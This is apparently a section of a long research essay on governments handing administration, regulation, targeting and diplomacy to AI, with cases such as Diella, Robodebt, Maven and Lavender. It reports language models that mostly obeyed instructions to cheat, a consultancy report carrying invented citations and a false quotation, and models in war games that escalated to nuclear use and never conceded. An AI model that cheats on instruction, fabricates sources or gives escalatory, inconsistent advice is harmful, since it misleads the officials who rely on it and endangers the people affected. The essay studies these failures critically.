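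There was a much larger difference in how often humans and language models obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-rolling one. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating was the most effective way to prevent it, but someone would have to anticipate every abuse. Newer models may behave differently, and so might people whose jobs are at stake rather than a few cents. Still, the result suggests that the power to refuse an order, which the people in Arendt's bureaucracy kept, is a real check.

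### Losing the ability to check

The loss of skill that Sahoo and others predict is hard to measure, because researchers have to test people without the AI after they have got used to it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this in 2025 with endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot them. They compared 795 examinations from before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site. The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between patients, was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

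A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the design can't show that AI caused it, because the clinics changed in other ways too. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that they did far more examinations in the later period, so the doctors may have been tired. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences. A randomised trial would give AI to some doctors and not to others, then test both groups without it in the same months. A busier clinic would then affect both groups, and any difference between them would be much easier to attribute to AI.

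In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. Among experienced doctors, the shares were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

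This study was planned in advance and lasted longer, but it wasn't randomised either, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. It also doesn't really contradict the Polish study. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies measured slightly different things, but a modest loss of skill would be compatible with both.

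AI might even improve training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six endoscopists and found better results in later examinations among those who had trained with AI. The sample was very small. AI that marks a growth on a screen also shows the trainee what to look for, while AI that drafts a finished housing decision may teach a new clerk much less.

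Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested something closer to this in a randomised trial published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026. They had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools, with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the group with the assistant scored 50% and the group without it scored 67%. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The trial measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost one they already had, but a ministry that recruits new clerks every year has reason to worry about both problems.

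### What short tasks leave out

Most of the randomised experiments lasted a few hours and tested people who could already do the work. They can show how today's clerks might respond to bad advice, but they provide little evidence of how successors who have never decided a case alone would respond.

Short tasks probably also make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. The Pakistani doctors who received bad advice got it in half of their cases, whereas a good housing system might make one serious mistake in several hundred. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a particular kind of object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. So as the housing system improved, clerks could become worse at catching the mistakes that remained. On the other hand, real clerks hear about appeals and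 talk to each other, so over the years they might learn where the system tends to fail, which participants in a short experiment can't do.

None of these experiments randomly varied how many cases people had to check or how much trouble they got into for objecting. We therefore know least about clerks who can see a mistake but have a backlog that their manager wants cleared. Experiments on individuals also can't show what an institution will do with the time AI saves. A hospital that needs 44% less reading could give its radiologists longer for difficult images or employ fewer radiologists, and employing fewer would make the AI much harder to remove.

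A government could test some of this itself by choosing at random which regional offices get an AI system first, then having every office decide the same set of test cases without AI once a year. Comparing offices in the same year would separate a loss of skill from the effects of most other changes. The results would take years, though, and if the system cut waiting times in the first offices, the others would demand it long before then.

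## Governments that hand administration and planning to AI

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give an AI system a place in its cabinet, at least in name. A year later, the head of its procurement agency said the project was still in development. Australia's Robodebt scheme used software that had no official title, and it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom didn't owe it. We should judge how much a government has handed over by what officials have stopped doing themselves, rather than by titles and announcements.

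### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes the cabinet's own figures of 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal in its first eight months. This work was useful because applicants had often bribed officials to get documents quickly, which they can't do with a website.

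On 11 September Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, unveiled a new cabinet that included Diella. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella would manage and award every public tender, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Albania has prosecuted 30 former high officials for corruption, and courts have convicted 10, according to Brojka (2026) in *AI in public Procurement*. The European Union, which Albania wants to join, regularly criticises the country's procurement.

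The legal documents provided for much less. Two presidential decrees, dated 12 and 15 September, made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own. AKSHI, the government's IT agency, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it.

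Diella's planned role has also shrunk. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that Rama said Diella will eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, a much smaller role than awarding them. In September 2026 Reida Kashta, the head of the procurement agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Two months later the avatar acted as a spokesperson, presenting a reform that would centralise procurement in a video. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that Diella was essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

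The system could still gain real authority over contract awards if officials signed every ranking of tenders it produced, even while ministers described it as an adviser. But it has not produced any rankings yet, so Albania's experience doesn't show whether officials would check them.

In December 2025 AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were put under house arrest. Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* (2026) reports that prosecutors are examining 19 tenders worth about €59 million and that both women deny the accusations. Nothing so far suggests that anyone used Diella to commit a crime.

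The alleged fraud bears on Rama's promise because an incorruptible system that only scored bids wouldn't have prevented it. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, prosecutors believe officials set unlawful criteria that favoured certain companies, and that businessmen intimidated competitors into withdrawing their appeals. The system would have applied the rigged criteria accurately and chosen the company they were written for. To stop this kind of fraud, Diella would also need to write the criteria and handle complaints, so there would be a good reason to give it more power at each stage. The people able to change its instructions would work for the agency under investigation, which is a concrete case of Wiener's objection about who controls the machine.

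### A challenge with nothing to strike down

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry without any basis in the constitution. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

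Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court called the case unprecedented and said that using a technological tool can't create, expand, transfer or replace a public power. The court said that these powers come from the constitution and the law, and that the body or official who holds one remains responsible for how they use AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants a clear legal basis for official uses of AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

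The challenge failed on procedural grounds, so the court never considered its merits. The court can review general rules in the abstract, but it held that these provisions were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and created no powers by themselves. The members of parliament also couldn't bring a dispute between state institutions, because they hadn't identified any power of their own that the decrees had taken.

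The Constitutional Court also concluded that Diella wasn't a minister. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judgment's description of Diella as an AI program with no legal capacity and no ability to act independently. The rules on who may become a minister, and which other interests a minister may have, therefore didn't apply to it. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi reached the opposite result from the same fact. They argued that a minister has to be a person who can bear political and legal responsibility, so the government couldn't dismiss the title as a question of image.

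The majority's reasoning is coherent, but it would not cover most accumulated delegation. The opposition lost partly because the decrees gave Diella no powers. If procurement officers later started to rely on its rankings, they would still legally make each award, and there might be no new decree to challenge. The principle that a tool can't transfer a power describes the law accurately, but officials could comply with it by signing whatever the tool recommended.

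A company that lost a contract because of such a ranking would be in a better position to sue than the 39 politicians were, because it could point to a particular decision and a particular loss. The court's remarks on oversight and suspension would then be useful, although they went beyond what it needed to decide this case and later judges might not follow them strictly. The requirement to be able to suspend the system could be the most demanding, because a ministry can't suspend a system that evaluates tenders unless it stops buying things or keeps staff who can evaluate the tenders.

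### The United Arab Emirates sets a deadline

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious programme of this kind. On 23 April 2026 its Cabinet said that AI agents would run half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. The agents would also help redesign policies and procedures. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as writing that AI is no longer a tool, because it "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time".

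These are targets. On 12 May the government reported on progress, and Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a team that was still identifying what the change would require. Neither announcement names a decision that an agent was already making alone. The meaning of "half" is also unclear, because the May report mentions half of "sectors and services" in one place and half of "processes and services" in another. A government with a thousand processes could meet the second version of the target by automating its five hundred simplest ones, such as renewing licences, and leave every difficult decision to officials.

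The announcements are also ambiguous about who will be in charge. The May report describes agents that make decisions "independently", but it also quotes the prime minister as saying that AI helps to design policies and supports decision-making, and that "our teams are leading this national transformation". These statements are compatible if people set the policy and software handles individual cases. If the software also redesigns the policy, they are compatible only if somebody has the time and knowledge to reject its designs.

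The government plans to rate performance by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI. Rating speed could create competitive pressure to delegate even in a housing ministry, which has no rivals and can't go bankrupt. A manager who keeps experienced clerks on a difficult category of cases may be right to do so, but will look slow beside a colleague who automates everything.

As a safeguard, the Cabinet plans to introduce the agents in phases, each based on assessments of performance and impact. It also says it will train every federal employee to use AI. This should help staff to give good instructions and perhaps to notice some mistakes, but it won't necessarily preserve their ability to do the work without AI, because a clerk can become very good at supervising an agent that processes visas without ever processing a visa herself.

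If the programme works, it may well strengthen the country's rulers. Weber's monarch depended on officials who knew more than he did and could quietly ignore him. Agents that carried out instructions faithfully would give the Cabinet more control over its own administration. The Emirates has no elected parliament that can remove its government, and its Federal National Council mainly advises. The same people would still govern residents, but through AI. That could change if the Cabinet came to rely on the agents for information about the administration, since it would have fewer officials who could check that information.

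A smaller project in China is further along. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced that 70 "digital employees" based on the language model DeepSeek had started work on tasks such as drafting documents and assigning residents' requests to departments. The district's rules require each one to have a named human guardian who is responsible for it, whereas Albania left open who would be responsible. No independent check has confirmed officials' claims about the time saved or shown how closely the guardians supervise the work.

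### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a better test of whether a government can take a task back, because it ran for years and then ended. The software compared two sets of records and did some division, so it wasn't AI in the modern sense.

Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held annual totals. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose a woman worked for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and claimed unemployment benefit for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the software would record A$1,000 for every fortnight. It would then count A$1,000 as undeclared income for each fortnight she claimed, and calculate a debt. If she couldn't find payslips from several years earlier to disprove it, she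 would have to pay.

Before the scheme, officials looked into discrepancies like this, for example by contacting employers, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. After the department automated the process in 2016, it issued up to 20,000 notices a week. It had removed from the process the people who would have seen that the woman was unemployed, and it expected her to look into the discrepancy herself.

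The royal commission that later investigated the scheme, led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, found that the government's own lawyers had warned the department in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging would probably be unlawful without new legislation. The 2015 budget still included the scheme and counted on it to save more than a billion dollars.

Newspapers were full of reports of false debts by January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme in April. That year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal. It accepted his decisions for the people concerned and kept using the same method on everyone else. The tribunal didn't normally publish decisions at that level, so other claimants had no way to learn of them. In 2018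 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left the advice in draft.

Two claimants brought the question to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019, but the department recalculated her debt, found that she owed nothing and argued that there was no longer a case to decide. Deanna Amato sued a few months later, after the government had taken her tax refund. In September 2019, while her case was under way, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that the method was unlawful. In November the department stopped relying on averaging alone, and the government conceded Amato's case.

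The government announced refunds in May 2020. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It also calculated that the scheme, which was supposed to save money, had cost the government about A$565 million overall.

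Robodebt ended because the department couldn't buy off one claimant in time and couldn't leave a senior lawyer's advice in draft. Public criticism, an ombudsman and a tribunal had all failed to stop it. Successful appeals may have helped it survive, because claimants who won no longer had a good reason to go to court.

The department could have stopped the scheme at any time without disrupting anything except its budget, but ministers had already promised the savings, and officials didn't want to tell them that the scheme was illegal. The usual explanation for why delegation becomes hard to reverse doesn't apply here, because officials still knew how to check someone's income and welfare payments didn't depend on the software. A delegated task can therefore be "impractical" to take back even when doing so would be technically easy, if it would embarrass everyone with the authority to do it.

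### Drafting the rules

Robodebt applied a bad rule, but people had written it. The minister in the imagined housing ministry took the more important step of asking the system to propose new regulations, and governments have begun to do the same.

The first well-known case was a minor city law in Porto Alegre, Brazil. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, asked ChatGPT to draft a law that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it only after it took effect. Rosário chose the aim, but ChatGPT added provisions he hadn't asked for, including a deadline for the city to replace the meter. His colleagues kept their formal authority, since they could read the whole text and reject it, but they didn't know there was anything unusual to check.

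In the United States, the volume of regulations to review has created pressure to delegate to AI. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, or about a hundred each working day. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had sometimes wrongly identified regulations as departing from the law.

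In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told colleagues that it didn't need perfect rules, or even very good ones, only rules that were "good enough". That is an alarming standard for a department that regulates aircraft and pipelines. A person set it, but Gemini made it easier to act on.

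American law still gives outsiders a chance to object. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its choices, and a court can strike down a rule the agency can't justify. These requirements apply whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. The non-delegation doctrines discussed earlier add little here, because they concern how much power Congress gives an agency, not how the agency uses it. But people need time to write and read comments. If agencies publish rules ten times faster, critics will have to ignore most of them or use AI to respond.

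Governments also use AI to read the responses. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult sorted the answers by theme, and the government reported that the tool's results were very close to those of officials. Officials who use it well could read more of the difficult responses. However, a minister who sees only the themes won't learn about an objection that fits none of them, which is the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux described.

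The United Arab Emirates has proposed the fullest version of this. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would connect the country's laws with court judgments, official procedures and public services. Its AI system would track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. Such a system could become hard to replace, as the one in the imagined ministry did by holding the only complete record of how the rules worked. Sheikh Mohammed said the system could make law-making up to 70% faster, but that was a prediction. The government hasn't published the evidence needed to tell how closely officials follow the system's suggestions, such as its proposals alongside the laws they adopted.

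Evidence about AI drafting is thin everywhere. It comes mainly from press releases, which exaggerate what works, and from leaks, usually by people who object. Nobody seems to have measured how much of an AI's first draft remains in published regulations, or how often officials kept the text because they agreed with it.

Checking has failed in at least one case. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report, costing about A$440,000, on the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judge in Amato's case, which had ended another automated welfare system. The government had paid for a human review, but neither the reviewers nor the department caught the false quotation. Deloitte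 disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded part of the fee.

### Planning the economy

Dubarle's governing machine and Asimov's Machines were both economic planners. Governments have tried to build something similar since the early 1970s, when Chile's socialist government hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design Project Cybersyn. Nationalised factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. The designers wanted the system to alert the factory first, and higher officials only if the factory didn't solve the problem in time. The telex network helped the government keep supplies moving during a strike in 1972, but the rest of the project was still largely a prototype when the military took power the following year.

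Economic planners today use AI mostly to forecast. Economists at the European Central Bank, for example, have checked the bank's inflation forecasts against a machine-learning model that allows for more complicated relationships between variables. A committee still sets the interest rate. The American economist Milton Friedman used to suggest replacing the Federal Reserve with a computer that increased the money supply at a steady rate, but no major central bank has handed its decisions to a machine.

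This may have more to do with volume than with principle. The Federal Reserve's committee normally makes eight scheduled interest-rate decisions a year. Its members have weeks to prepare, have large staffs, and must defend each decision in public. Automating the decision would save almost no labour, while a welfare department that makes thousands of decisions a day has much more to gain. If that is the pattern, AI will take over the administration of economic policy long before it takes over the most prominent decisions, which it will influence mainly through forecasts. A committee that receives only one forecast and can't produce another has little real choice.

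There seems to be no well-documented case of a government letting an AI system divide a national budget, as the imagined hospital system does. In industrial policy, the evidence is mostly local. Officials in Futian said one of their AI assistants helped screen companies the district might want to attract. An official can ignore such a shortlist, but is unlikely to invite a company that isn't on it.

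The tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025 show how hard it can be to tell whether AI influenced a decision. For most countries with which the United States had a large trade deficit, his administration divided the deficit in goods by the value of imports and then halved the result. Economists found this strange, and people soon discovered that several chatbots suggested something similar when asked for a simple way to set tariffs. But the chatbots could have learned the idea from the same sources as the officials, and the formula is crude enough that officials could have devised it without AI. The administration published the formula, but that didn't reveal where it came from, and nobody has shown that AI played any part.

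### Could these governments take the work back?

The table applies the five questions about sovereignty to the cases with the most evidence. For the Emirates, the answers describe the plan.

| | Diella | UAE agents | Robodebt | US rule-drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Online services, with tenders promised | Half of federal services by 2028 | Calculating and claiming debts | Reviewing and drafting regulations |
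| **Revocable in law?** | Yes, by the government | Yes, by the Cabinet | Yes, by ministers | Yes, by the agency |
| **Revocable in practice?** | Easily, so far | Only if staff can still do the work | Yes, at a political cost | Yes, while it employs people who can draft |
| **Who decides unforeseen cases?** | Officials | The announcements don't specify | Often nobody, unless the claimant objected | Agency lawyers, if they notice |
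| **Who sets the scope?** | The prime minister | The Cabinet | Ministers and senior officials | Political appointees |
| **Whom do people obey in a conflict?** | Officials | The Cabinet | The department, until a court intervened | The head of the agency |

People set the software's scope in all four columns, so AI does not rule any of these governments. If the software has shifted power, it has mostly moved it from claimants, clerks or the public to the people who chose the software. Robodebt let a few senior officials pursue 433,000 people for debts, which they could never have persuaded enough clerks to do by hand.

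Robodebt's income averaging continued for about five years after the first legal warning, although the scheme should have been easy to end. It was unlawful, claimants could use payslips to show that its arithmetic was wrong, and the department didn't depend on it. A competent AI system would be harder to challenge, because most of the people it refused would have no obvious error to show a judge. Officials would also have a better reason to keep it, and after five years fewer of them would remember how to manage without it.

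## AI in military, security and diplomatic decisions

Robodebt ended because people who received its demands could take the department to court. People on a military target list usually don't know they are on it, and going to court may not help those who do. In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a US federal court to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, a preacher it linked to al-Qaeda. The judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought it raised a political question, and an American drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in Yemen the following year.

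Secrecy also keeps voters from seeing what a government has delegated to AI. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that the most consequential uses of AI in foreign policy are the least visible. States don't want rivals to know which tasks they have automated, and suppliers have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 research papers, mostly by title and abstract, and identified 12 that evaluated AI for this kind of work.

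Unlike a housing ministry, armed forces also have rivals, and some of their decisions allow very little time. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen. Most targeting allows more time. An air force planning strikes on weapons stores, for example, sets its own pace, and a commander who slows down gives up some military advantage but won't be hit in the next minute. There is pressure to delegate in both cases, but in the second it comes largely from how many targets the commander wants.

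### Maven

The US military's main AI platform is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines information from satellites, drones and other sources, identifies possible targets and suggests which weapons to use on them. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

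In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. His memo called for AI-enabled decision-making to become "the cornerstone of our strategy", according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. Palantir says its software doesn't make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets.

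Nothing in the public record contradicts Palantir, but approving a target could mean anything from studying a file for an hour to clicking a button. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, a senior official said that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, they could spend 72 seconds on each. Nobody has reported a team working at that rate, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published how long its officers take or how many recommendations they reject.

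To go back to working as it did in 2003, that corps would also need nearly 2,000 more people who knew how to do the job. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, which leaves the military with fewer alternatives if Maven fails.

### Lavender

The most detailed account of how officers treat an AI system's recommendations comes from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked about 37,000 of them.

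According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was correct for about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male, and added nothing but "a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

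The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. This is partly compatible with the officers' account, because officers could have skipped a check that the rules required. The officers described constant pressure from above to produce more targets, which would mean that the check failed more because they lacked the time and standing to do it properly than because of automation bias. But the two sides disagree about what Lavender was for, and no outsider has been able to inspect it.

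If the officers are right, Lavender had real authority over which individuals became targets, while senior commanders kept control of the policy. The commanders chose the score above which someone counted as a militant, accepted that about one in ten of those identified would be the wrong person, and decided how many civilians a strike could kill. They could have changed any of this the next day. So mid-level officers lost most of their say, much as Australian welfare staff did under Robodebt.

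The story came from people who had done the work. If the army had also automated the approvals, fewer officers could have described them to a journalist.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, fought openly with the US government over who could set the limits on military AI. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. Maven also used Claude.

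The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and that September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

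On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk in March. The Defense Department ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation. The statute behind it covered sabotage by an adversary, and she found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, because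 the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

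Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, citing three earlier cases in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The government reasonably argues that elected leaders should decide which lawful uses to allow, and that commanders can't rely on software whose maker might restrict it during an operation. But if a supplier can't set limits, the law is the only limit left, and "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where the law has few rules on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's condition would have kept a person involved in lethal decisions, but only as long as the company insisted on it.

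Both sides in this dispute were human institutions, arguing about who sets the scope of an AI system's work. Wiener's objection about who controls the machine had become a question for judges. As for practical revocability, the department began removing Claude in the same year that the number of Maven users doubled, so it evidently didn't depend on one company's model, though it hasn't shown that it could manage without any such model.

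Other governments may have less control over their suppliers. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland has signed a contract for Palantir's Maven to support its military decisions. If Poland and Palantir disagreed about permitted uses, Poland would be dealing with a foreign company that answers to American courts.

### Language models in war games

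No government has said that it lets a language model decide whether to use force, but officials could ask one for advice in a crisis, and researchers have tested what models might recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead gave models written scenarios and a fixed list of options, and asked every question five times.

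| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 3 | 8 |
| **Amount of play** | 21 games, 329 turns | About 380,000 answers, including arms control and other topics |
| **Nuclear threats** | Threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76% of games | 8% to 22% of answers about crises, depending on the model |
| **Nuclear use** | Tactical weapons in 95% of games | Under 2% of answers about crises |

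Part of the apparent contradiction between the results comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If the players had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each choice, they would use at least one in nearly half of all games.

The rest probably comes from the design. Payne's models had an opponent to beat, and in some scenarios they were told that an opportunity might not come again. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the two effects. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which was then escalated by a rule that simulated accidents.

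In Payne's 21 games, no model used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Real leaders sometimes concede, as in 1962, when the United States secretly agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement that removed Soviet missiles from Cuba.

Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression in an AI adviser. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model answered each crisis question five times and gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked once would get a confident recommendation with reasons, and no sign that the model might have answered differently if asked again.

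Neither study had people answer the same questions, so we can't tell whether officials would have been calmer or more consistent. The models' behaviour can also be changed. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple interventions greatly reduced escalation in an earlier war game in which every model had tended to escalate. This is encouraging, but it means whoever configures the adviser can influence how warlike its advice is.

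### Advice, drafting and decision in diplomacy

Experiments on negotiation are further from real diplomacy, partly because the agents don't have to get their agreements through a parliament. In a 2025 competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, people wrote instructions for language models, which then held about 180,000 negotiations with each other. Agents with a warmer manner tended to do better. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), models represented countries in repeated rounds, and their interactions were more stable when they could exchange one short, non-binding message before each move. *TradeWar* (2026), a trade-negotiation test, comes with a warning that it isn't meant to guide real policy.

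Foreign ministries mostly use AI for smaller tasks. Staff at the US State Department have a chatbot, StateChat, that helps them summarise, translate and draft documents. Since 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry has had a computer-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, who reads out consular statements written by people. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department planned a use with more serious consequences. AI would review foreign students' social media accounts to find students who appeared to support Hamas, so that the department could cancel their visas.

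Governments hand over different amounts of control when they use AI to draft, advise or decide. When AI drafts, it proposes the words and an official can change them. When it advises, it influences what the official thinks is true or worth considering. When it decides, its output takes effect without anyone's approval. A draft is often easier to check than advice, because the official can read all of it. An official who receives a list of suspicious accounts can't easily tell which accounts the system wrongly included or missed. There seems to be no documented case of a foreign ministry letting AI accept treaty terms or impose sanctions on its own.

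### What leaders have reason to keep

Leaders have stronger reasons to keep making these decisions themselves than a minister has to keep deciding housing renewals. Leaders who lose a war can be removed from office or killed, and commanders can face trial for unlawful attacks. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. As with interest rates, we should expect leaders to keep the rare and prominent choices and hand over the thousands of routine ones beneath them, a pattern that Maven fits.

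The available evidence suggests that people still control the use of force, which Shulman thought essential. For now, the danger may be that fewer people share that control, because a leader who needs 20 targeting staff instead of 2,000 has fewer people who might refuse an unlawful order.

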